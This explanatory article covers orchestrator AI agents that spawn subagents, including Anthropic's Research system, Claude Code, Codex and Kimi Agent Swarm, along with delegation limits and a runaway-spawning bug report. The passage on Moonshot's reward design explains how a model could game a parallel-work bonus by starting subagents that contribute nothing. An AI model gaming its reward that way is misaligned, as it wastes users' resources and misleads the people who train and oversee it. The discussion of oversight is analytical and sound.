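# Orchestrator agents that spawn subagents within one user request

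## Orchestrators, subagents and the single request

An orchestrator is an AI agent that answers a request by starting other agents, called subagents, giving each of them part of the work and combining what they return. Anthropic described a research assistant of this kind in June 2025. The design has since spread, and OpenAI says ChatGPT's "ultra" setting also works this way. The user still types one prompt and gets one answer, but anywhere from a couple of model instances to hundreds may have worked on it.

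### Tokens, tools and the agent loop

A large language model (LLM) reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or pieces of words, and providers bill by the token. The context window is the text that an instance, one running copy of the model, can take into account at one time. Instructions, conversation, documents and the instance's own earlier output all take up room in it. In June 2025 the window of Anthropic's research assistant held 200,000 tokens, and the software cut off anything beyond that. Windows have since grown, and by November 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, could let a subagent's history reach as many as a million tokens before the tool condensed it, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. A larger window is only a partial solution, though. OpenAI's *Subagents* (May 2026) uses the term "context rot" for the decline in performance as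 a conversation fills up with less relevant detail.

A language model only produces text, so it uses a tool by writing a tool call, a short structured block that names the tool (such as web search) and supplies its inputs. Ordinary software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the context window. The model then reads the longer context and writes its next step. An agent is a language model that calls tools in this loop until it judges its task done. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's shorter definition, "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Developers commonly add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds, according to Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024).

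Anthropic has used the example of a request to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Spencer Stuart's *2025 information technology sector snapshot* (2025) covers 69 such boards, with an average of 9.8 directors each, so a full answer would include about 676 board seats. A single agent would search for the first company, read a page or two, note the names and go on to the next. If it reads 5,000 tokens per company, it will have read 200,000 tokens after 40 companies, enough to fill a context window of the 2025 size, with 29 companies remaining.

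Anthropic reported that its single agent failed on this request, running slow searches one after another, while a version with subagents found the correct answers. This is a vendor's account of one query, so it illustrates how subagents can help but is weak evidence of how much they help.

### How an orchestrator hands out work

Starting a subagent is one more tool call. In Claude Code the tool has the name Agent, and its main input is a prompt that the orchestrator writes. The software responds by starting a new model instance, usually with a context window of its own, and that instance runs its own loop. Anthropic's developer documentation of November 2026 specifies what crosses the boundary. The subagent gets the prompt and some standing material such as project instructions, and nothing of the parent's conversation. The parent gets the subagent's final message and none of the steps that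 led to it. (A variant, the fork, starts with a copy of the whole conversation.)

For the board list, the orchestrator might look up the 69 companies itself and then write 69 prompts, each asking a subagent to find one company's current directors, prefer the company's own website or latest filing, and return only the names. Each subagent reads its 5,000 tokens and sends back perhaps 100, so the orchestrator's window takes in about 7,000 tokens instead of 345,000. If all the searches run in parallel, the wait is only as long as the slowest one. The pages each subagent read, and any choice it made between conflicting pages, stay only in its own transcript.

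Subagents can also start subagents. The one assigned to a company that has just merged might start two, one for each of the old boards. All the agents that descend from one request form an agent tree, with the orchestrator at the root. In July 2026, OpenAI also used the word "tree" to describe a feature of its API. Once a developer turns the feature on, the root agent "becomes eligible to spawn a tree of subagents" and also writes the final response.

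The terms are recent. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes "orchestrator-workers", a design in which a central model breaks down the task, delegates the parts and synthesizes the results. Anthropic's later *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) calls the workers subagents and recommends starting with this design for most uses. OpenAI made subagents generally available in its coding tool, Codex, in March 2026, and Willison's *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex* describes them as very similar to those in Claude Code.

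### Who decides that another agent should start?

Several other arrangements also put many model instances on one problem, and most of them are called "multi-agent". They are distinguished by who or what decides, during the run, to start another agent. With an orchestrator, a model decides. Here, "decides" means only that the model's output contains the call that starts the new agent, and that no person or prewritten program dictated that call.

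Anthropic classifies its own products by who coordinates the work, which is a broader criterion than who starts each agent. Coordination is a matter of degree, but an engineer can determine from a log who started an agent, because each start is a distinct event. In Claude Code, each start appears as a call to the Agent tool, and every message from a subagent includes the identifier of the call that started it, so an engineer can reconstruct the tree of agents afterwards.

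**Sampling** means running the same prompt several times and choosing the best or most common answer. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) contrasts xAI's Grok 4 Heavy and OpenAI's o3-pro, where every instance solves the same task, with Anthropic's research assistant, whose instances work on different subtasks. If the board list were sampled five times, five agents would each attempt all 69 companies, and each would fill its context window at about the fortieth. In plain sampling, whoever configures the system sets the number of agents before the run. An orchestrator can also choose to give three subagents an identical task, and it is still an orchestrator by the test.

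A pipeline is harder to distinguish from an orchestrator from the outside. A programmer could write a short script that calls a model once for each of 69 companies and merges the answers, and an observer would see the same 69 instances working in parallel. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls such a system a workflow because it follows "predefined code paths". The two behave differently when circumstances don't match the plan. If the index added a seventieth company last week, the script will miss it, while an orchestrator that comes across the news can start one more subagent. Developers sometimes want the script's rigidity, and OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide from July 2026, lists the need for "a fixed, deterministic execution graph" as a reason to build something else.

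In one Claude Code feature, Claude writes a script for the task, and the script starts the subagents. This script is part of the orchestrator because a model wrote the plan after the request came in. A script that the vendor wrote and ships with the product is much closer to a pipeline.

In a group of peers, no agent leads. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* describes agents that work through a shared store that all of them can read and write, with no central coordinator, and agents that react to events on a common message channel. For the board list, whoever set up the group might start ten agents that share one spreadsheet, each filling in whichever row is still empty until a time limit ends the work. Anthropic's "agent teams" look similar because the teammates take tasks from a shared queue and keep running from one task to the next, but a coordinating agent starts them. The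 test therefore groups teams with orchestrators, which seems right because a team also starts from one request.

Separate sessions are the simplest case. A user can open ten Claude Code windows and give each a tenth of the companies. The user decides when to start each agent and does so by hand. Anthropic's *Orchestrator workers* (2024) presents the orchestrator as a replacement for this repeated manual prompting.

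Codex in June 2026 shows that the test can give a mixed answer. According to OpenAI's guide *Subagents*, it started subagents only when the user explicitly asked. One sample prompt in the guide lists six points to review and asks for one agent per point. An experimental tool started one worker for each row of a spreadsheet, so a file with 69 companies would produce 69 workers. In both cases the user decides the number of agents and the division of labour beforehand, and the model carries out the order. A user who only adds "use subagents" leaves both decisions to the model. Claude Code does not need such a phrase. According to Anthropic's documentation in November 2026, Claude decided on its own when to start subagents and how many to start. As products leave more of these decisions to the model, it becomes harder to tell from the user's prompt what will run.

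### What counts as human initiation

Human initiation is the act by which a person starts a run, such as sending one prompt. A run is everything the agent tree does from that act until its last agent stops. Someone who requests the board list has initiated 69 searches without choosing, foreseeing or approving any of them. The hard cases depend on this distinction between initiation and approval.

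Claude Code lets users save a prompt that runs later in the cloud, either at set hours, when another program calls a web address, or when something happens in a code repository. If a user schedules the board-list request for every Monday at six, they may have forgotten it by the fourth Monday. It is more accurate to say that the user initiated the schedule and a clock started the run. Anthropic's rules for these tasks make a similar distinction. A trigger shows only that an authorized session stored the prompt earlier, so the prompt is "not live user input" when it runs and cannot count as consent to anything the agent does. The user's connection to the run is weaker still with repository triggers, because a code change proposed by a stranger or another program may start it.

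In a looser variant, Anthropic lets users repeat a prompt within an open session without specifying an interval. After each round, Claude chooses a delay of between one minute and one hour, or ends the loop. The loop expires after seven days, so even if Claude always waited the full hour, a single human action could lead to up to 168 rounds.

A follow-up message sent during a run is clearly a human act, but it redirects the run rather than starting one. It therefore does not count as a new initiation, even if the orchestrator responds by starting twenty more subagents. For example, a user who sees the subagents returning last year's directors can write to the orchestrator, or open one subagent's transcript and write to that agent directly. In Claude Code, a live message from the user can also grant approval, which a timed prompt cannot. If every agent has already stopped when the message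 arrives, the message starts a new run and counts as an initiation.

An agent can also resume a subagent that has finished. Suppose the subagent for one company returns nine names and stops, and the orchestrator then finds that the company has ten directors. The orchestrator can send that subagent a message, and Claude Code will resume it with its full history and the same identifier, without a new call to the Agent tool. Some subagents can resume others in the same way. No person initiates the restart, and the number of distinct agents in the tree stays the same although more work is being done. The test about who starts agents therefore has to cover restarts too, or it will undercount. Under Anthropic's rules, no agent's message counts as the user's approval. If the user personally stopped a subagent, Claude Code blocks other agents' messages from resuming it until the user writes to it.

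One argument that people keep control of these systems is that every run begins with a human request. Timed prompts already strain that premise, and even where it holds, its value depends on what happens between the request and the answer. The board list raises three questions about this. The first is who, if anyone, checks the 69 partial lists before the user relies on the merged one, in which a wrong name looks just like a right one. The second is how many tokens and how much time the work uses, since the user did not set its extent and may not see it. The third is whether pressing stop while forty subagents are running stops all forty and any subagents they have started.

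## How one request turns into many running agents

When one request leads to many agents, there has to be a plan for what the subtasks are, which agent does each one, and what to do with the results. The orchestrator can keep the plan in its context window and revise it as results arrive, or it can write the plan as a script that ordinary software then runs. Training can shape both, because a developer can reward a model for delegating until it does so without instructions. This matters for human control because a user can read a script before it runs, but a turn-by-turn plan isn't complete until the run is over, and a learned tendency to delegate can be seen only in what the model does.

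### Anthropic's Research system

Anthropic's engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* (13 June 2025) was the first detailed public account of such a system in a commercial product. Willison, until then a sceptic of multi-agent designs, wrote that he had seen nothing else on the subject "anywhere near this practical". Anthropic also published the system's prompts, which ArthurChiao (2025) reprinted in English beneath a Chinese translation of the post, *Anthropic 是如何构建 Multi-Agent Research 系统的*. The prompts show how delegation works in more detail than the post does, because they contain the instructions given to the models.

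When the user submits a question, the software starts an orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the LeadResearcher. The orchestrator makes a plan and saves it to a memory outside its context window. In a long run, the plan could fall outside the window, and without the saved copy the orchestrator would have no record of which subtasks were still open.

Following its prompt, the lead agent first classifies the question. For a depth-first question, such as what really caused the 2008 financial crisis, it should define three to five perspectives on the same issue. A breadth-first question, such as the board list, splits into independent parts. A straightforward question, such as the current population of Tokyo, needs a single investigation. The parts of a breadth-first question aren't always known at the start. For a comparison of tax systems in the European Union, the prompt recommends first sending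 one subagent to fetch the current list of member countries, then starting four more for northern, western, eastern and southern Europe.

The lead agent also has to choose how many subagents to start, and early versions did this badly. Some started 50 subagents for a simple query. Anthropic concluded that agents are poor judges of how much effort a task deserves, and wrote numbers into the prompt. In the post's version of the rules, simple fact-finding takes one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison takes two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research can take more than ten subagents. The prompt that ArthurChiao reprinted has somewhat different bands:

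| Query | Subagents | Example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | This year's tax deadline |
| Standard | 2–3 | A comparison of the top three cloud providers |
| Medium | 3–5 | The impact of AI on healthcare, with one subagent each for regulation, clinical use, economics and technology |
| High complexity | 5–10, at most 20 | Birthplaces and ages of Fortune 500 chief executives, with 50 executives per subagent |

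The default for most queries is three subagents. Even the simplest query gets one, so a question about the tax deadline passes through three model instances: the lead agent, a subagent and an agent that adds citations.

For large requests, the orchestrator is prompted to prefer a few capable subagents to many narrow ones. For the board list, that would mean perhaps ten subagents with seven companies each instead of 69 with one each. At 5,000 tokens per company, each subagent would read about 35,000 tokens, which fits easily in its context window. The Fortune 500 example is harder to reconcile with the rest of the instructions. Each subagent has a limit of 20 tool calls, so one with 50 chief executives to look up would have to find pages that cover several of them.

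A subagent receives little information beyond the lead agent's task description, so much depends on what that description includes. At first Anthropic let the lead agent write short instructions, for example to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent then investigated the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then required every description to include an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The lead agent's prompt includes an example description on the same topic, a long paragraph that names the chip manufacturers whose quarterly reports the subagent should read first and the government programmes it should check afterwards. The example also tells the subagent to prefer original sources to news aggregators.

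The lead agent then calls a tool named run_blocking_subagent, usually three to five times at once. Each subagent sets itself a budget of tool calls, from under five for a simple task to 15 for a very difficult one. It starts with short, broad searches and reads the most promising pages in full. After each result, it writes out what it has learned and what is still missing, then chooses the next query. If it can't reconcile two conflicting sources, it should report both versions and let the lead agent resolve the conflict.

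These numbers are mostly advice, and they don't all agree. One passage of the subagent's prompt recommends under five tool calls for a simple task, while another sets a minimum of five. The limit of 20 calls is stricter, since according to the prompt the system will terminate a subagent that exceeds it. The rule for subagents is never to create more than 20 "unless strictly necessary", which leaves the decision to the model.

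The word "blocking" in the tool's name means that the lead agent waits for its subagents. In June 2025 it could not continue until the whole batch had returned, and Anthropic acknowledged that one slow subagent could hold up the entire system. Once the results are in, the lead agent combines them and decides whether to run another round. For example, if two subagents return different directors for a newly merged company, it can start a third to settle the point. The prompt instructs the lead agent to stop when further research brings diminishing returns and to write the report itself. It also instructs the lead agent to expect no clarifications and not to ask the user questions, so the model makes every decision about further rounds.

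A subagent can save long results to an external store and send the lead agent only a reference, instead of passing the results through the lead agent's context. This saves tokens and avoids losing detail through repeated summarizing.

When the research loop ends, the software passes the report and its sources to the CitationAgent, which adds references and must leave everything else unchanged. A check compares its output with the original and rejects any version whose wording or spacing has changed. Because the software starts this agent without a model deciding to, the last step counts as a pipeline attached to an orchestrator. The CitationAgent adds a reference only where a source directly supports a claim. It cannot delete unsupported claims, so they stay in the report without a citation.

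### Subagents in Claude Code

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* (2025), Anthropic wanted agents to create new subagents and carry on without waiting for every result, but said that coordination, shared state and error handling still posed problems. By November 2026, its coding tool, Claude Code, worked in roughly this way. According to Anthropic's documentation, a subagent that Claude starts from the main conversation runs in the background by default, so the user can keep working with Claude in the meantime. The result arrives later as a notification, which the software marks as an automated event so that the model doesn't mistake it for a user message. In an ordinary terminal session, the default settings don't let Claude wait for any subagent except the one that fetches web pages.

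Claude decides when to delegate by comparing the request with short descriptions of the available subagent types. One built-in type, Explore, searches a body of code without access to the normal editing tools, and Claude specifies whether the search should be quick, medium or very thorough. Users can also define their own types, and Anthropic advises including a phrase such as "use proactively" in the description to encourage Claude to delegate more readily. These descriptions can be saved in a project's files, where they can affect how many agents later requests start.

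The fresh context also has a drawback. If the user mentioned ten minutes ago that one folder is out of date, a subagent won't have that information unless Claude includes it in the message that hands over the task. The built-in Explore and Plan subagents also don't load the project's standing instructions, which saves time and tokens. Anthropic advises restating in the request to delegate any rule that must reach the subagent.

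This dependence on Claude's wording applies even when the user picks the subagent. Typing @ and a subagent's name guarantees that the subagent runs, but the user's message still goes to Claude, which writes the task prompt.

A fork avoids missing context because it inherits the entire conversation so far, along with the parent's system prompt, tools and model. Like any other subagent, it returns only its final result. Forks suit tasks that would otherwise need a long briefing, and problems that call for several attempts from the same starting point. However, a fork also inherits any irrelevant material in the conversation, which a fresh subagent would not. In November 2026, Claude could start forks on its own unless the user turned this off, but a fork could not start further forks.

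Ordinary subagents could start others, down to a default limit of three layers. Anthropic's example is a reviewer that starts a separate verifier for each problem it finds. In a terminal session, the reviewer waits for its verifiers and then sends one summary to the main conversation, which receives nothing directly from the verifiers. The number of verifiers depends on how many problems the reviewer finds, so neither the user nor the main agent can know it when the reviewer starts.

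### Plans in the form of a script

In all of these cases, results return to a model, which reads them and chooses the next step. A dynamic workflow in Claude Code instead puts the plan in code. Anthropic's October 2026 documentation defines it as a JavaScript program that Claude writes for the task and a separate runtime executes in the background. The program contains the loops and branches and keeps intermediate results in its own variables, so only the final answer enters Claude's context. Anthropic recommends workflows for jobs such as migrating 500 files, where the subagents' summaries alone could crowd the context window.

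Three functions do most of the work. The function agent() starts one subagent. Given a list, pipeline() starts a subagent for every entry, while parallel() launches several agent tasks together and lets the script continue only when the last has finished. In simplified form, a workflow for the board list could look like this:

```
companies = agent("List the IT companies in the S&P 500")

boards = pipeline(companies,
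    company => agent("Find the current directors of " + company))

checks = parallel([
    () => agent("Find boards of implausible size in: " + boards),
    () => agent("Find directors who may have left in: " + boards)
])

return agent("Write the final list from: " + boards + checks)
```

This script contains five calls to agent(), but with 69 companies, agent() runs 73 times. Although the second function's name suggests a pipeline, no programmer fixed this process in advance.

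Small choices in such a script can change the answer. When a subagent fails permanently inside pipeline(), its place in the list holds an empty value, and Anthropic's own sample script filters out empty values. A board list built that way would cover 68 companies, and the user couldn't tell from the answer that any were missing unless the script also counted them. Claude can add that count, but the user would have to read the code to know whether it did.

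The runtime can also start more agents than the script calls for. If a subagent's output stops arriving for long enough, the runtime automatically restarts it from the same prompt, up to five times. The new attempt has no record of the stalled one, but any file changes the stalled one made remain.

A user can stop one of Anthropic's workflows and relaunch it in the same session. The runtime then goes through the agents in their original order. Agents that had finished return their saved results, and agents that were still running start over. If an agent failed or its prompt changed, that agent and every agent after it run again, even those that had succeeded. For example, if the thirtieth company's subagent failed, only the first 29 results are reused. A relaunched script has to make the same calls as before, so Anthropic prevents scripts from reading the clock or generating random numbers.

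A script is much easier to inspect than a plan spread over many turns of a conversation. Claude Code saves each script to a file, which the user can read, compare with an earlier version, edit, or keep as a command for later. But the user can't always tell from a script how many agents it will start. In one pattern Anthropic suggests, agents search for problems in rounds until a round finds nothing, so the number of agents depends on what they find.

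Scripts also make it easy to have agents check one another. Claude Code comes with a workflow called deep-research, which searches from several angles, compares the sources and removes claims that fail the comparison. If the checking agents could not examine a claim, perhaps because of a technical error, the report lists it as unverified. Deep-research goes further than the CitationAgent of 2025, which could not remove anything. But Anthropic wrote the script, so the workflow is closer to a pipeline, and it runs only when a user calls it by name.

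### Training a model to delegate

Prompts and scripts rely on a model that already delegates sensibly. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, trained for this directly. Its Agent Swarm uses an orchestrator that learned through reinforcement learning, a method in which a model attempts many tasks, software scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the score for the Kimi K2.5 model as

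$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}$$

Here $r_{\text{perf}}$ rewards success on the whole task, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards running subagents in parallel, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards subtasks that subagents complete. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the last two rewards count, and Moonshot gradually reduced both weights to zero during training.

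The parallel bonus addresses the tendency to do everything serially. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 60% of questions correctly when working alone, but only 50% in its first attempts at splitting the work. If the only reward is 1 for a correct answer, working alone averages 0.6 and splitting averages 0.5, so training would push the model towards working alone before it had learned to split tasks well. If the two bonuses together add 0.4 to each attempt at splitting, splitting averages 0.9 and the model keeps practising it.

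The same bonus can also lead to needless splitting, because a model could collect it by starting subagents that contribute nothing. The finish bonus makes this harder by requiring subagents to complete their subtasks, but trivial subtasks are easy to complete. If the model answers a simple question correctly 95% of the time with or without subagents, splitting it earns a reward of 1.35 with the bonuses, while answering directly earns 0.95. The bonuses help get the model to explore, but keeping them would distort its behaviour. Once both weights reach zero, the two approaches earn the same reward on that simple question. Splitting still earns more on questions where the model has learned to do it well, such as 0.8 against 0.6 when splitting succeeds 80% of the time.

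Moonshot also measured critical steps, which show how much running agents in parallel shortens the work. They correspond to the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. If each company on the board list takes five steps, one agent needs 345 steps for all 69. With one subagent per company, plus one step to start them and one to merge the results, the critical path is seven steps. If the orchestrator instead starts ten subagents but gives 60 companies to one of them and a single company to each of the others, the critical path is still 302 steps. This arrangement would score well on the number of agents but not on critical steps.

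During the first stage of training, Moonshot kept the subagents frozen, so only the orchestrator learned. The argument for this is that credit is hard to assign. When the final answer is wrong, the orchestrator may have divided the task badly, or a subagent may have misread a page. If both were trained at once, the orchestrator could be penalized for a subagent's mistake even when it had divided the task well. It would also be learning to direct subagents whose abilities kept changing. With frozen subagents, any improvement in the score over many attempts comes from better orchestration. Moonshot trained the agents jointly in a later stage. It has not published the full algorithm, so outsiders can't easily reproduce the training or determine how much each part contributed.

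Moonshot gradually removed its incentive for parallel work, while *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) limits how much its orchestrator, ParaManager, can gain from it. ParaManager's score adds up rewards for a correct answer, the right output format, diversity and efficiency. Part of the diversity reward is a fixed amount given when the number of calls in a round reaches a threshold, so further calls don't increase it. The efficiency reward gives the model a reason to keep the run short.

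*SwarmBench* (2026) provides some evidence of how models with this kind of training behave. It prompted various models to act as orchestrators and measured the average number of subagents running at once and the reduction in elapsed time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer. According to the paper, savings depend on how well the orchestrator structures the work, for example by avoiding redundant waiting and repeated tasks. The result is consistent with Kimi K2.5 having learned to use many agents more thoroughly than it learned when they help. This evidence is only suggestive, because the benchmark compared finished models that differ in many ways besides this training.

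A trained orchestrator still makes a new plan for each request, either in its context or in a script. Training changes how readily it delegates, which is harder to adjust than a prompt. Anthropic could lower the default number of subagents in its Research system by editing one line of the prompt, but a developer has to override a learned tendency with instructions or train the model again.

### From explicit requests to proactive delegation

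The decision to use subagents has partly moved from the user to the model. This shift is clearest in OpenAI's products. In May 2026, Codex still needed an explicit request to use subagents, and OpenAI noted in its documentation that they use more tokens than a single agent. By September 2026, OpenAI had one set of rules for Codex on the user's computer and another for ChatGPT Work, which runs agents in an environment that OpenAI hosts. Claude Code treats ordinary subagents differently from workflows.

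| Product and date | What leads the model to start extra agents |
|---|---|
| Codex, May 2026 | An explicit request from the user |
| Codex on the user's computer, September 2026 | A direct request, or an instruction in a project file or skill |
| ChatGPT Work at most settings, September 2026 | An explicit request from the user |
| ChatGPT Work at the Ultra setting, September 2026 | A request, or the model's judgment that parallel agents would significantly improve speed or quality |
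| Claude Code subagents, November 2026 | A request, or the model's judgment |
| Claude Code workflows, October 2026 | A request, or the model's judgment if the user has turned on the ultracode setting |

Local Codex can now take a standing instruction to delegate from a project file called AGENTS.md or from a skill, which is a reusable set of instructions. A colleague may have written either one, so the person who types the request may start several agents without having asked for them or knowing that the instruction exists.

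Ultra goes further because it lets the model start subagents without anyone writing an instruction to delegate. It also selects the highest level of reasoning effort, so someone who chooses Ultra to get a more careful answer also permits this delegation.

Like Ultra, Claude Code's ultracode setting lets the user opt in once, and Claude then decides for each task whether to run a workflow. A user can turn it on without changing the effort level, but starting a session with the ultracode command-line option raises the effort too. The word "ultracode" also works as a keyword for a single task, but only in a prompt that a user types, not in a scheduled prompt or a comment that another program relays into the conversation.

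The shift from user control to model control has been uneven. Anthropic's Research system was choosing its own number of subagents in June 2025. Four months later, Willison (2025) wrote that he had recently discovered Claude Code would use subagents if he told it to, and he demonstrated this by adding "Use sub-agents" to a request for software documentation. Explicit requests remain useful even in tools that delegate on their own. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends directing Claude towards subagents when a task involves exploring ten or more files or has at least three independent parts, which suggests that the model does not always recognize these cases.

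With ultracode on, one request can now turn into several workflows in a row, such as one to understand the code, one to change it and one to verify the change. The setting normally lasts for one session, but a user can also make it the default for every session. After that, each substantive request can start a group of agents because of a choice the user made once, before knowing what the requests would be.

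## How many agents one request can start

Four quantities determine how large a run can get, though vendors tend to advertise a single number of agents. An agent's children are the subagents it starts itself. Depth is the number of layers of subagents below the orchestrator. Concurrency is how many subagents run at the same moment, and the total is how many start over the whole run. For the board list with one subagent per company, the orchestrator has 69 children, the depth is one and the total is 69. If the software lets only 20 subagents run at a time, concurrency never exceeds 20, but the total is still 69. If the subagent for a merged company starts two of its own, the depth rises to two and the total to 71.

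### The size of a full tree

Suppose every agent above the bottom layer starts $b$ subagents, and there are $d$ layers below the orchestrator. The first layer then has $b$ subagents, the second has $b^2$, and so on, so the total is

$$N = b + b^2 + \dots + b^d$$

With five children per agent, three layers hold 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 subagents. Five layers hold 3,905.

| Layers | 3 children per agent | 5 children per agent | 10 children per agent |
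|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 30 | 110 |
| 3 | 39 | 155 | 1,110 |
| 4 | 120 | 780 | 11,110 |
| 5 | 363 | 3,905 | 111,110 |

The bottom layer holds 125 of the 155 subagents. These are also the furthest from the user, since their results pass through two other subagents before they reach the orchestrator.

Real trees will usually be much smaller than this, because tasks get narrower at each layer. An agent that only has to look up one company's directors has little reason to split the work again. But a standing instruction can cause agents to keep splitting it anyway. In Claude Code, most subagents load the project's instruction file. If that file contains a rule to divide every review into five parts and give each part to a subagent, the subagents receive the rule too, and each may apply it to its own part. OpenAI has warned Codex users that allowing more layers can turn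 a broad instruction to delegate into "repeated fan-out", which uses more tokens, takes longer and puts more load on the user's computer.

### Limits in current products

The table gives the default limits for Claude Code and Codex from Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation. The workflow limits come from Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*. Kimi's figures are capacities that Moonshot AI advertises in *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, so they may not be enforced limits.

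| Product and date | Layers | Running at once | Started in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code subagents, November 2026 | 3 | 20, but no limit with ultracode on | No limit |
| Claude Code workflows, October 2026 | Not specified | 16 | 1,000 per run |
| Codex, June 2026 | 1 | 6 | No setting for a total |
| Kimi Agent Swarm, April 2026 | Not specified | 300 | Not specified, but about 4,000 steps per task |

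Users can change most of these numbers. Claude Code users can set the concurrency cap for subagents to any positive whole number and the cap for workflows to any whole number from 1 to 256. Users can also change the depth limits in Claude Code and Codex.

None of the limits applies to a whole request. Claude Code counts running subagents per session, and the limit of 1,000 agents applies to each run of a workflow. With ultracode on, a single request can lead to three workflows in a row, which could start up to 3,000 agents in total. Forks are the only subagents that get the tool for starting workflows, so 20 ordinary subagents can't each start a workflow of 1,000 agents.

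Kimi's figures are harder to interpret. Moonshot AI advertises 300 subagents at once. In one passage it claims "more than 4,000 tool calls", and in another up to 4,000 steps, of which the main agent oversees 15. If 300 subagents shared 4,000 steps equally, each would take about 13, enough for a few searches and a short summary. Moonshot AI's main example is a request for the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches. It describes using 100 subagents for this task in one passage, one per niche, and 300 in another.

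Google's Antigravity coding tool has a similar feature, which was in preview in late 2026. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a group of named agents that split a task and coordinate on a shared message board, while a verifier checks their work. According to MCP Directory's *How 93 Agents Built an OS in 12 Hours* (2026), an earlier Antigravity demonstration ran 93 agents, which made 15,314 calls to the model, or about 165 each, and used 2.6 billion tokens. These figures are from one run and don't show how many agents the software allows.

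Everyday use is probably far below these numbers, even for heavy users. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, people at the 99th percentile of the company's own daily Codex users regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day. Sixty hours is equivalent to an average of two and a half agents running around the clock, or seven or eight running throughout a working day. The figure covers all of a person's requests, so it doesn't show how many agents a single request started.

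### What each kind of limit does

When the number of running subagents reaches the concurrency cap, attempts to start more fail. If Claude tries to start all 69 subagents for the board list at once, 20 start and 49 attempts return an error with an instruction not to retry. Claude can start more once fewer than 20 are running. The list will be incomplete unless Claude returns to the other 49 companies later or looks them up itself.

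The cap can also keep a deep tree from reaching its full size. Suppose the orchestrator starts five subagents, and each of those tries to start five more. In a terminal session, a subagent doesn't finish until the subagents it started have finished. If waiting subagents count as running, five in the first layer and 15 in the second use all 20 slots, and no agent in the second layer can start a third layer until a slot opens. Those agents will probably do the work themselves, and the tree will stop well short of 155 subagents.

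Over a longer session, though, the cap limits only how fast subagents start. If each one takes three minutes, 20 slots allow 400 subagents an hour, or 3,200 in eight hours. Anthropic sets no limit on the session's total, so the run ends when Claude stops delegating, the user intervenes or the account reaches a usage limit.

Even the number running at once can exceed 20, because a finished subagent that Claude resumes takes a slot without any check against the cap. For example, Claude could start 20 subagents, wait for them to finish, start 20 more and then send follow-up questions to the first 20, leaving 40 running. New starts would fail until the number dropped below 20, but further resumes would still go through. A fork that the user starts by hand also takes a slot, and the cap never blocks it.

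Claude Code enforces its depth limit by removing the tool for starting subagents at the bottom layer, so an agent there has to do its task itself and return one result. (A fork keeps the tool but gets an error if it tries to use it.) This reliably stops recursion but doesn't restrict the breadth $b$. With $d = 1$, the formula reduces to $N = b$. For example, the 69 workers that the spreadsheet tool in Codex would start for the board list all fit within the default limit of one layer. With six running at a time and a default limit of 30 minutes per worker, the batch could take up to six hours.

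Codex users can also limit which agents delegate on their own initiative. A contributor to the OpenAI forum thread *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context* recommends the Ultra setting for the root agent and the Max setting for its subagents. The subagents then reason at length but don't inherit the instruction to delegate proactively. This makes further layers of subagents less likely, but it depends on the model following its instructions.

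Only a limit on the total number of agents caps the size of the whole tree. Anthropic limits each workflow to 1,000 agents to prevent runaway loops, such as a script that keeps searching for problems because it finds another in every round. A workflow also can't give its agents a list of more than 4,096 entries in one call. The runtime rejects a longer list with an error, because silently cutting it off would drop part of the work. A list of 2,000 files is short enough, but if every file got its own agent, the workflow would reach the 1,000-agent limit halfway through.

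A ceiling of 1,000 is far above what most tasks need, so Anthropic adds two softer measures. First, it advises Claude by default to aim for fewer than ten agents when writing a workflow, or fewer than five on the cheaper Pro plan. The prompt can override this advice, so a user who asks for one agent per company would get something like the 73-agent script for the board list. The second measure is a warning in the progress line when a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or its projected use passes 1.5 million tokens. The run continues unless the user stops it, and no warning appears when ultracode is on.

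### Runaway spawning

In June 2026, a Codex user filed a public bug report after simple review tasks used up a weekly allowance within hours. Vaughan's *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation* cites the bug report's main figures. Codex created 248 sessions in two days, and the logs showed 632 concurrent session loops within one second. The allowance ran out 20 to 50 times faster than it would have with a single agent.

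The figure of 632 probably overstates the number of agents, because it is a count of log entries. If each agent had its own session, there were at most 248 agents over the two days, and some sessions must have produced several entries in that second. The 248 sessions are better evidence of runaway spawning, but the default cap of six threads would not have prevented them. Six threads over 48 hours provide 288 hours of running time, or about 70 minutes for each session.

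Vaughan blames the proactive mode in Codex, in which the model may delegate without an explicit request. On 22 June, OpenAI merged a change that replaced three conflicting settings with one and made delegating only on explicit request the default for new threads. OpenAI had proposed this change before the user filed the bug report, so it wasn't a response to that report. GitHub numbers bug reports and code changes in one sequence, and the report has the higher number. The user may have been running an older version or have turned on proactive mode.

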